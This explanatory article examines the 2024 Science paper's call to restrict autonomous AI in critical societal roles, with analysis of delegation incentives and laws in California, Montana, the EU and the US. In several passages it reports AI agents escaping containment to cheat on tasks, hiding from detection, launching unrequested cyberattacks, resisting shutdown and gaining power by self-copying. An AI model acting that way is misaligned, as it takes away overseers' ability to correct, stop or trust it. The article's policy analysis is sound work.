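# Limiting autonomous AI in critical societal roles until safety is assured

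## What did the 2024 Science paper ask governments to do, and why?

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* is a short policy paper that 25 researchers published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its first two authors are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who won the 2018 Turing Award. The others include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar; and Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics who died before the paper appeared.

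The paper came out the day before governments met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety. Its authors thought governments had done too little since the first summit, held six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), co-author Philip Torr called for a move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The authors took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within the current decade or the next.

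For AI in general, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommended that governments give expert oversight bodies far more funding. The US AI Safety Institute then had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The paper also recommended that governments require rigorous risk assessments, put the burden of proving safety on developers, and write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones. For exceptionally capable future systems, it recommended that governments have stronger powers ready, including the power to restrict "their autonomy in key societal roles". A key societal role is a function on which many people depend, such as running a power grid, a bank, a court or a military command.

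### Autonomous AI systems and loss of control

An autonomous AI system pursues goals and acts in the world without a person deciding each step. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to send has little autonomy, while a system told to cut a company's delivery costs has much more if it picks suppliers, places orders and reroutes lorries itself. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published the first version of the paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023. They described the autonomy of existing systems as limited, but pointed out how quickly developers had adapted GPT-4, a language model, to browse the web, carry out chemistry experiments and operate other software.

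Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively correct or stop AI systems. It can happen without the AI having human motives. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio explained how it might begin. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then adjust it by trial and error so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward only approximates what the developers want, and where it depends on human approval, the model can also earn it through flattery or deceit. Staying in operation and gaining control over resources help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal may come to resist shutdown even though nobody trained it to.

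Bengio offers these as hypotheses, but the incidents that prompted the post did happen. During 2026, AI agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These containment failures were less serious than a permanent loss of control, but they make the mechanism harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

### What the clause covers

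The clause on autonomy is one item in a single sentence, and each part of that sentence narrows it.

The paper's recommendation applies to exceptionally capable future AI systems, and its example is models that could circumvent human control. A present-day credit-scoring program falls outside it, however many people depend on the bank that runs it. The paper gives no test for deciding which systems qualify. One could argue that some systems of 2026 already do, since an agent that escapes containment and hides the fact looks rather like a model that can circumvent human control.

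The paper asks governments to "be prepared" to limit AI autonomy in critical societal roles. This requires legal authority and expert staff to be in place in advance, but not an immediate limit. The request fits the authors' wider preference for rules that respond to events. According to the University of Oxford release, strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced rapidly and relax if progress slowed. The authors still wanted these rules to be law, and Russell described the paper as a call for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

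The limit would last "until adequate protections are ready". It has no fixed end date, so in principle it could end quickly or never.

Finally, the paper uses the verb "restrict", so an AI system could stay in use in a hospital or a bank and lose only the authority to act alone. One version of such a rule would require human approval, so that a doctor must accept each proposed treatment before it takes effect. A looser version would require only human monitoring, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Either would be a role restriction, meaning a rule that limits what an AI system may do by itself in a named function and does not affect its other uses.

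The other four powers listed in the sentence act mainly on the developer or on the model as a whole. Licensing controls who may develop such a system. A halt stops development and deployment when worrying capabilities appear. Access controls limit who can use or reach the model, and information security protects it from theft, including by state-level hackers. A role restriction would also bind the organisation that uses the system, which might be an electricity company or a ministry that had no part in building it.

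The 2023 version did not include the power to restrict AI autonomy in critical societal roles. TIME reported that its 24 authors were calling on governments to manage extreme risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues already warned that, without governance, companies and countries might seek an edge "by delegating key societal roles to AI systems with little human oversight". For exceptionally capable systems, however, they listed only licensing, pausing development, access controls and information security. Seven months later, in May 2024, they had added the restriction on autonomy and widened "pause development" to a halt on development and deployment.

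### Why organisations might hand over control

The paper describes two ways in which AI systems could gain power over important functions. A system with undesirable goals could take power by winning people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers, copying itself across servers, and exploiting security holes to control the computers behind banking, supply chains or the military. People could also simply give AI systems this power. In the 2023 version, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "may not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over".

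A role restriction bears most directly on the handover of critical roles to AI systems. If AI systems became faster and cheaper than human workers, a person checking each AI decision would be the slowest and most expensive part of the process. An organisation that kept paying for the check would lose ground to a rival that dropped it. Each organisation would therefore have a reason to drop it, whatever it thought of the danger, and AI systems would end up in critical roles without anyone having decided to put them there.

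The *Science* paper cites two earlier works for this argument. One, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), describes the incentives. A system that needs less human intervention costs less to run, and it may also perform better because it can search through solutions its operators would never have thought to specify. Militaries face similar pressure. If one fields a system without the delays of human decision-making, others may feel forced to follow. Power can then pass to AI systems gradually, as separate groups each delegate a function. The overall risk may be serious but seem too small to any single group to change what that group does.

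Critch and Russell (2023) reached the same conclusion in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, through a fictional story called "The Production Web". Companies adopt software that helps managers, then find that it can do nearly all of the managing. Firms that insist on keeping human workers at the centre fall behind on price and fail. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another because automated firms respond faster, and eventually they form a production loop that needs no people. By the time people conclude that the loop is harming them, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot easily switch it off. Critch and Russell stress that the people in the story never agree on when, or how much, to slow down.

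An example with two competing firms and invented figures shows the incentives. Each firm earns 10 before costs, and human approval of AI decisions costs it 2. A firm that drops approval while its rival keeps it takes 4 worth of business from the rival. Each firm that drops approval also adds to the risk of a shared accident, such as a market crash, and that added risk costs each firm 3 on average.

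| | Firm B keeps approval | Firm B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps approval** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 1, B: 11 |
| **Firm A drops approval** | A: 11, B: 1 | A: 4, B: 4 |

Whatever B does, A comes out 3 ahead by dropping approval, because it saves 2, wins or keeps 4, and bears 3 of extra risk. B reasons the same way, so both drop approval and end up with 4 each instead of 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both firms to keep approval would leave each better off, which neither firm could achieve by acting alone.

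With the other figures fixed, though, the trap exists only if the added risk lowers each firm's payoff by between 1 and 6. Above 6, self-interest alone would lead a firm to keep human approval. Below 1, both firms would do better without it, and a rule requiring it would be a waste. So the argument depends on the factual premise that delegation is dangerous enough to do more harm than good overall, but that too little of the danger falls on the delegating firm to deter it. Counting harm to people outside the two firms, which the table leaves out, makes that premise easier to satisfy.

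Chan and colleagues considered an objection that amounts to the case above 6. AI systems often fail in practice, and firms that expect failures may decline to hand over important work. They judged this barrier weak compared with the hype and financial pressure to adopt AI. Their argument, like Critch and Russell's, is a plausible forecast from incentives, not based on measurements of firms that lost business because they kept human checks. The two works are not independent support for the *Science* paper, because both share co-authors with it. Russell co-wrote one, and David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj co-wrote the other.

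The closest real case that Critch and Russell offer is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible. People could step in afterwards and reverse the damage, so the episode is evidence of how fast delegated systems can go wrong together and of how much it helps when people can still intervene.

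The table also shows why a limit in one place may achieve little. If the law binds only firm A, A earns 1 and B earns 11. Critch and Russell made this point about data-protection rules in Europe and California, writing that unless other places adopt the rules, they "may simply serve to determine where harmful algorithms operate".

Krueger returned to the argument as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which predicted that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. The paper added that companies that profit from replacing people gain money they can use to influence the state. The same pressure that removes human judgement from a role can therefore also weaken the law that protects it.

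Bengio has since put more weight on companies' ability to choose. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, he rejected AI companies' claim that they are trapped in a race: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The speech was about the companies that build AI, whereas the delegation argument is mostly about those that use it. The two positions are compatible because competition can make delegation the best move for each firm under the present rules, and governments can change those rules.

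### What the paper leaves open

The clause does not specify which roles count, how much autonomy is too much, who decides, or what protections would be adequate. The authors' later statements only partly answer these questions.

The most recent ones deal with who decides. In the same speech Bengio asked that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, and that governments license the most advanced AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The proposal sets no standard for the proof and names no roles. Because it tests the whole system before release, it also has no obvious way to handle the case that the 2024 clause seems to address, a system safe enough to sell but not to run a power grid alone. That month Bengio also told the news agency AFP that autonomous agents were the central threat and called for guardrails similar to nuclear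 arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The comparison indicates how strict the limits should be, but not what they should contain.

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues proposed some ways to slow the loss of human influence, but conceded that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

The best guidance on which roles to restrict predates the *Science* paper. When the paper came out, its co-author Sheila McIlraith urged governments, in the University of Oxford release, to act "before AI is integrated into our critical infrastructure". A year earlier, Chan and colleagues had suggested that society might agree on a threshold of agency and forbid the use of any AI system above it in consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. This is probably the nearest thing to a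 blueprint for the clause, though it is blunter, since it would keep the system out of the sector altogether.

They also supplied terms for describing how much autonomy a system has. In their account, a system has more agency when its operators specify less about how it should reach a goal, when it affects the world more directly, without a person in between, when it behaves more as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and when it plans further ahead. Autonomy in the everyday sense corresponds mostly to the directness of a system's effects. A factory robot can work for hours without an operator and still have little agency, because it only makes the product it was built to make. This distinction matters when drafting limits on AI roles. A bank could require staff to approve every loan, but an AI system would still direct its lending if it set the strategy for the next five years.

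## How can a law limit what AI may do in a particular role?

A legislature that wanted to turn the *Science* paper's clause into law would have to settle five things:

- which roles the rule covers
- which AI systems it covers within those roles
- how much those systems may still do alone
- which authority enforces the rule
- what, if anything, would lift it

The choices affect one another. A strict limit may have few drawbacks if it covers only a narrow class of systems, but the same limit can disable safety equipment if it covers every automated system, as California's lawmakers discovered.

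### Four forms of role restriction

Suppose a storm brings down a transmission line and nearby lines begin to overload. An AI system in the utility's control room calculates that the best remedy is to reroute power through another substation and cut off 5,000 homes for an hour. What the system may do next depends on how the law restricts it.

The strictest limit bars AI from making decisions. On a power grid, the system may forecast loads and display them, but a person must work out the switching plan and order it. A less strict limit lets the system make the plan but requires an operator to approve it before switching starts. A looser one lets switching start at once while an operator monitors it. The loosest lets the system run the grid unmonitored, provided the utility can return to manual control within a set time. To do that, the utility must keep trained staff, working switches and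 a rehearsed procedure.

These forms differ most when the operator does nothing. Under a ban or human approval, the homes keep their power and the lines keep overloading, while under human monitoring the AI system's plan goes ahead. The safer form depends on whether delay or a wrong action would do more damage, and on a power grid either could be worse.

Approval also takes time. If the system proposed 600 actions in an eight-hour shift, a lone operator would have 48 seconds for each and might not spot a bad proposal in that time. Some grid equipment has to act in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve.

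A guaranteed return to manual control is the loosest form of limit on its own, but the stricter forms depend on it. An operator who rejects the AI system's plan needs another way to run the grid. If the utility has let its staff's manual skills lapse, the operator has no practical way to refuse the plan.

### California's SB 833

California's Senate has voted once, unanimously, for human approval of AI actions in critical infrastructure. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025. The first version, included with the later ones in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), only declared an intention to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The bill as it stood in July would have required any state agency that used AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure to ensure that a person monitored the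 system in real time and approved each plan or action before the system carried it out.

The bill defined critical infrastructure broadly, as systems so vital to the state that losing them would have a debilitating effect on public health, safety or economic security. The sectors it listed included dams, nuclear reactors, food and financial services. But the rule applied only to state agencies, so it did not cover private electricity companies. Even the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, might not have been covered, because it is legally a nonprofit corporation. *SB 833* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still used the operator as an example because it was about to become the first in North America to manage grid outages with AI.

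The committee's concerns included loss of control. Its analysis described AI systems that had gamed their goals or evaded oversight in tests, and warned that in critical societal roles "such misalignment could prove catastrophic".

An amendment that month weakened the approval rule. An earlier draft had exempted only existing systems that would become unstable if paused for human oversight. The new text let an agency replace prior approval with periodic review whenever its own oversight staff found approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. Real-time monitoring would have stayed compulsory, so in practice the agency could have replaced human approval with human monitoring. The staff would have been judging a system that their own agency wanted to run smoothly. The bill set no penalty for a wrong judgement, and the only outside check was a yearly summary to the state's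 Department of Technology.

There was already reason to distrust self-assessment. The department had asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said they used none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that manage critical infrastructure.

The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, and the privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July. Five business groups opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry association, but the approval rule itself drew little stated objection. TechNet's arguments to the committee were about a separate duty to report AI incidents, which McNerney agreed to drop.

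Cost was probably the larger obstacle. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, put the Department of Technology's costs at $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and then $2.6 million a year. The total across all agencies might have reached tens of millions of dollars a year. The state fire department reported that it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate what that cost. The committee set SB 833 aside in August 2025 and declined to advance it on 13 August 2026. The bill died when the two-year legislative session ended.

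### California's SB 1011

McNerney had meanwhile tried again with SB 1011 (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). The bill covered only electricity and gas, but it included private utilities.

As introduced in February 2026, the bill was far stricter than SB 833. It would have barred utilities from using high-risk automated decision systems that could execute actions or update records on their own. It would have required a person to approve every output, and a licensed engineer to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision. Before relying on a high-risk system, a utility would have had to file a safety plan and run the system in a staging mode for 18 months, or another period set by the regulator, while people audited and approved every change.

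*SB 1011* (2026), an analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, pointed out that the bill's definition of "automated decision system" was broad enough to cover devices that utilities have used for years and that need not involve AI. These include automatic reclosers, which cut power to a line when they detect a fault and restore it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas pipelines in an earthquake. Making these devices wait for human approval would defeat their purpose and could cause fires or injuries. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban".

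Lawmakers responded by leaving most of the decisions to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026), the commission would have had until 1 January 2028 to adopt standards for AI in grid and gas operations. The standards would have had to require human approval for any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material operational effect. The commission could also have prohibited a utility from using an AI model that it found would harm safe, affordable and reliable service.

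The April version also specified what real approval requires, in wording that GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) preserves. Reviewers had to have relevant expertise, enough time and information to evaluate the output, and authority to reject it without suffering for it. The utility could not set targets or design the work in ways that made rejection impractical. The Senate Committee on Appropriations deleted these criteria in May to lower costs and give the commission more flexibility, as its *SB 1011* (2026) explains. The deletion was a loss because the remaining text left the commission to decide what "meaningful" review meant.

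The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof. Under the original bill, a utility had to file a safety plan and complete the trial before it could use a system. Under the final version, utilities still had to show that they met the commission's standards, but the commission had to find harm before it could ban a model. The *Science* paper would put the burden of proof on the developer.

Three Senate committees approved the bill, by votes of 13–3, 7–2 and 5–2. Utility customers would have paid for the commission's work, at an estimated cost in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Trade unions sponsored the bill, which also protected utility workers' jobs. San Diego Gas and Electric, Southern California Gas and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Opponents argued that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI, and the Chamber thought the new definition of an AI model was still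 broad enough to include decades-old control systems. Public utilities objected to following the commission's standards because they answer to locally elected officials.

On 28 May 2026 McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file, as LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records. The full Senate never voted on it, and it too expired when the session ended.

McNerney might have done better to narrow the definition than to loosen the rule. Engineers can check a recloser's fixed logic in advance, so having a person approve each operation adds nothing. A learned system that plans how to reconfigure the grid is much harder to check beforehand, and many of its plans can wait a minute for a person to approve them. A bill could require approval for those plans and exempt fast protective equipment.

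### Montana's SB 212

Montana's lawmakers started with the loosest of the four forms and then dropped it. SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits government. It requires any government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January, also required organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure facilities to be able to disable the AI system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Every year, they had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI system.

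Lawmakers later removed this duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that the organisation write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system" and take account of a recognised framework in it. The section does not require a person to approve or monitor what the system does, or to be able to take over.

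Even that duty may apply to few systems. State law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure facility, including power plants and water systems. But Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits "critical" AI to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. It also excludes AI intended for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

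The Senate passed the bill 50–0 and the House 61–38, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were heading the wrong way on AI "because of fear-mongering".

The act may also make it harder to restrict AI's roles in the future. The original bill listed the ability to return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling government interest, but the enacted version lists a risk management policy instead. A Montana city that wanted to restore the deleted human-control requirement would have to justify it under the act's strict test, though the legislature could pass a new law.

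### The European Union and the US government

The EU AI Act relies mostly on human monitoring. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. For these uses, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect malfunctions, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

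The law requires human approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration and border authorities where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

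In the United States, the White House budget office has told federal agencies when to stop using AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. The required minimum practices include testing before deployment, assessing impact, monitoring for harm and training staff. If a system performs inadequately, the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system.

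After the deadline of 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others had met the requirements. Some agencies had unfinished work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline altogether. Others had reclassified some of their uses, which may be proper but also lets an agency avoid the rule by deciding that a use was never high-impact.

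Military rules set stricter limits on a much smaller set of decisions. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean they must approve each shot. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, both before development and before fielding, but the directive exempts some defences against fast incoming attacks if an operator supervises them. The first draft of SB 1011 had no comparable exemption for reclosers.

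### Shutting down a model instead of limiting its role

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down entirely. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

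The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure after a serious incident. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

Until such an incident, the bill would let a covered model run a power grid alone. Afterwards, an order could cut off every customer at once, whether they used the model to control substations or draft emails. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to make companies able to move dependent operations to a backup. But the backup may have to exist at the electricity company, and a company that only uses someone else's model would generally fall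 outside the bill. The duty that Montana deleted would have filled this gap.

The *Science* paper's clause applies to exceptionally capable systems in key societal roles. The Kill Switch Act selects systems by a rough measure of capability, while the California bills select them by role and would have covered quite simple software. No law or bill described here uses both criteria, though doing so would answer much of the complaint about reclosers.

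### Which limits could evidence of safety lift?

The paper wanted limits to last until adequate protections exist. Most of these texts contain nothing comparable.

| Text | Main limit | What evidence of safety could change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 833 (dead) | Human approval, or monitoring with periodic review | Nothing; approval gives way only if it is disruptive |
| SB 1011 as introduced (rewritten) | Ban on independent action, with approval of every output | Lets a system into use after a trial, but approval continues |
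| SB 1011 final version (dead) | Approval rules set by the commission, which may prohibit a model | The commission could take it into account |
| Montana SB 212 (law) | Risk management policy | Nothing; there is no limit on autonomy to lift |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (law, not yet applicable) | Human monitoring, with override and stop | Oversight varies with risk, but the duty has no end |
| M-25-21 | Suspension of inadequate high-impact AI | Use may resume once the agency complies |
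| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Human judgement over the use of force | Testing can allow fielding, but the duty remains |
| US nuclear policy (law) | Positive human action to carry out a launch decision | Nothing |

SB 833 is the clearest example of the mismatch. Agencies would have assessed each system's safety every year, but even a perfect safety record would not have been grounds for relaxing the approval rule. The rule could have been relaxed immediately because of an inconvenient delay, even if the system had a poor record.

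M-25-21 is closest to the paper's design, because it allows an agency to use AI only if conditions are met, and allows use to resume once they are. But an agency complies largely by completing procedures, such as a test and an impact assessment, and the agency that wants the system also makes most of the judgments about whether it is acceptable. The trial period in the first version of SB 1011 came closer to requiring evidence from the role itself, since the utility would have had to observe the system working on its own network for 18 months. But the committee's analysis of that version lists no error rate or other result needed to pass.

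A permanent limit can still be the right choice. Keeping a person in a nuclear launch decision guards against machine error, and people may also want a human being to answer for the decision. This second reason is weaker for a power grid. If an AI system came to run the grid more safely alone than with an operator approving its plans, a permanent approval rule would cause avoidable deaths or waste money for little benefit.

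## What would show that an AI system is safe enough for a critical role?

In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted limits on autonomy to last until adequate protections were ready, and they proposed safety cases as the way to judge whether AI risks are acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies already write them for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. Bengio and colleagues wanted the developers of the most powerful AI systems to write them too. This would put the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator could refuse permission without first showing that a system was dangerous.

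They put the burden of proof on developers for two main reasons. Tests easily miss problems, so a regulator that had to prove danger would often fail even when the danger was real. Governments may also be unable to build the necessary expertise quickly, while developers already know their own systems well. Governments would still set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts and outside auditors to check each case, run their own tests, and hold developers liable if a safety claim proved false.

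### A safety case for a power grid

The control-room system from the earlier storm example reroutes power when a line fails. If the utility wanted to replace human approval with human monitoring, a much simplified safety case might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this network, the system makes fewer than one grave error per million decisions. A grave error is one that blacks out a hospital, endangers a repair crew or starts a spreading failure. |
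| Hazards | A broken sensor makes a live line look dead. A storm differs from any in the training data. An attacker feeds in false readings. The system hides outages to improve its score. |
| Mitigations | A separate, simple program blocks any command that would overload a line or switch on one under repair. Operators can take over within a minute. |
| Evidence | Two years of the system's proposals alongside operators' decisions, simulations of past storms, deliberate sensor faults, and timed rehearsals of manual control. |
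| Conditions of use | This version of the model, on this network, with trained operators on shift. If any of these changes, approval returns until someone has reviewed the case. |

The safety argument depends largely on the blocking program. It is short and compares each command with fixed limits, so engineers can inspect it line by line, which they cannot do with a large learned model. Designers of driverless cars use a similar arrangement, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "Doer/Checker/Fallback". If the grid system issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and the blocking program misses one dangerous command in 1,000, then one dangerous command gets through per million decisions. This calculation is valid only if the two fail for unrelated reasons, which would not be the case if both relied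 on the same broken sensor.

The developer could not write this case alone. It knows how it trained and tested the model, but the utility knows the lines, the staff and the local weather. It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proof for dangers within the model, but the organisation that uses the system has to share the burden of showing that it is safe for a particular role.

### The Nimrod safety case

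A safety case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. BAE Systems had finished its part of the safety case about two years earlier, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had then done the rest.

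The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government and published his review in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left a large share of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

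Haddon-Cave recommended reforming the method. He wanted shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft could understand and use, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to confirm safety.

An AI developer has at least as strong a motive to confirm that its system is safe, because it wants to sell it. A reviewer therefore needs access to the model and the raw test results, enough time to look for hazards the developer missed, and the power to refuse approval. A long record without disaster can also mislead, since the Nimrod's design flaw was there for decades before it killed anyone.

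### How much evidence does a rare failure need?

A clean record is still evidence, because it puts a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a system has made n decisions without a grave error, and each decision had the same independent chance p of producing one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. For example, 3,000 decisions without a grave error support a claim of at most one grave error per 1,000 decisions.

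*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. By the same method, a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

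Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. For injuries, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

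To illustrate with invented figures, if the grid system makes one decision every five minutes, it makes 105,120 a year. Supporting a claim of less than one grave error per million decisions would take about 3 million decisions without a grave error, or 28.5 years at one site. That target is not especially strict. At exactly one grave error per million decisions, a single site would have one about every nine and a half years, and a country with 100 such sites would have about ten a year.

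Running the system at 100 sites for three and a half months might not replace a longer trial at fewer sites, because all the sites would use the same model. A flaw that one type of storm exposes could therefore affect many of them at once. The shorter trial might also miss the winter.

Errors at a single site can also cluster. During a storm, a dozen decisions in an hour may all depend on the same mistaken reading of the network. If every hour's decisions succeeded or failed together, each hour would count as one trial, and the 28.5 years would become about 342 years. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the same problem for driverless cars, whose performance on one mile may not be independent of their performance on the last.

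Updates are a further problem because test results support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them (*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, 2021). AI companies replace their models far faster than a utility could complete such a trial. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release its successor in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

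An assessor can sometimes build on earlier evidence of safety. Conservative Bayesian inference combines a system's operating record with evidence from its design and earlier testing. The assessor states only what that earlier evidence justifies, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and then calculates from the least favourable assumptions that fit the statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method to new versions of a driverless car and to the same car in a new environment. If there is good reason to think an update made the car no worse, the assessor can still use some of the old record. This is hard to establish for a large language model, because retraining can change its behaviour in unintended ways.

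The same family of methods can support gradual deployment. A company starts with few vehicles, so an early failure does limited harm, and expands as its record of safe operation grows. At each stage it needs to justify only the next period of operation, which takes much less evidence than justifying the system's whole lifetime of use.

### Driverless cars in California

California has expanded the autonomy of driverless cars in roughly this way. Under the rules in force in 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles issued three kinds of permit: one to test cars with a safety driver, one to test them with nobody at the wheel, and one to offer them to the public. To carry paying passengers, a company also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which SB 1011 would have put in charge of AI on the grid.

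In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over with her trapped underneath. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on 24 October.

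The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown it video of the collision without the dragging, which Cruise disputed. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. A permit system that depends on a company's evidence will fail if the company can choose which evidence to hand over.

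The suspension worked much as the *Science* paper's clause would require. The regulator withdrew permission for Cruise's cars to drive alone but let the company keep its permit to test them with a safety driver. The regulator could act within weeks because it already had the legal power. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the project in December 2024.

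Waymo kept its permits and grew. In September 2026 it completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver across five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. By the same comparison, they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

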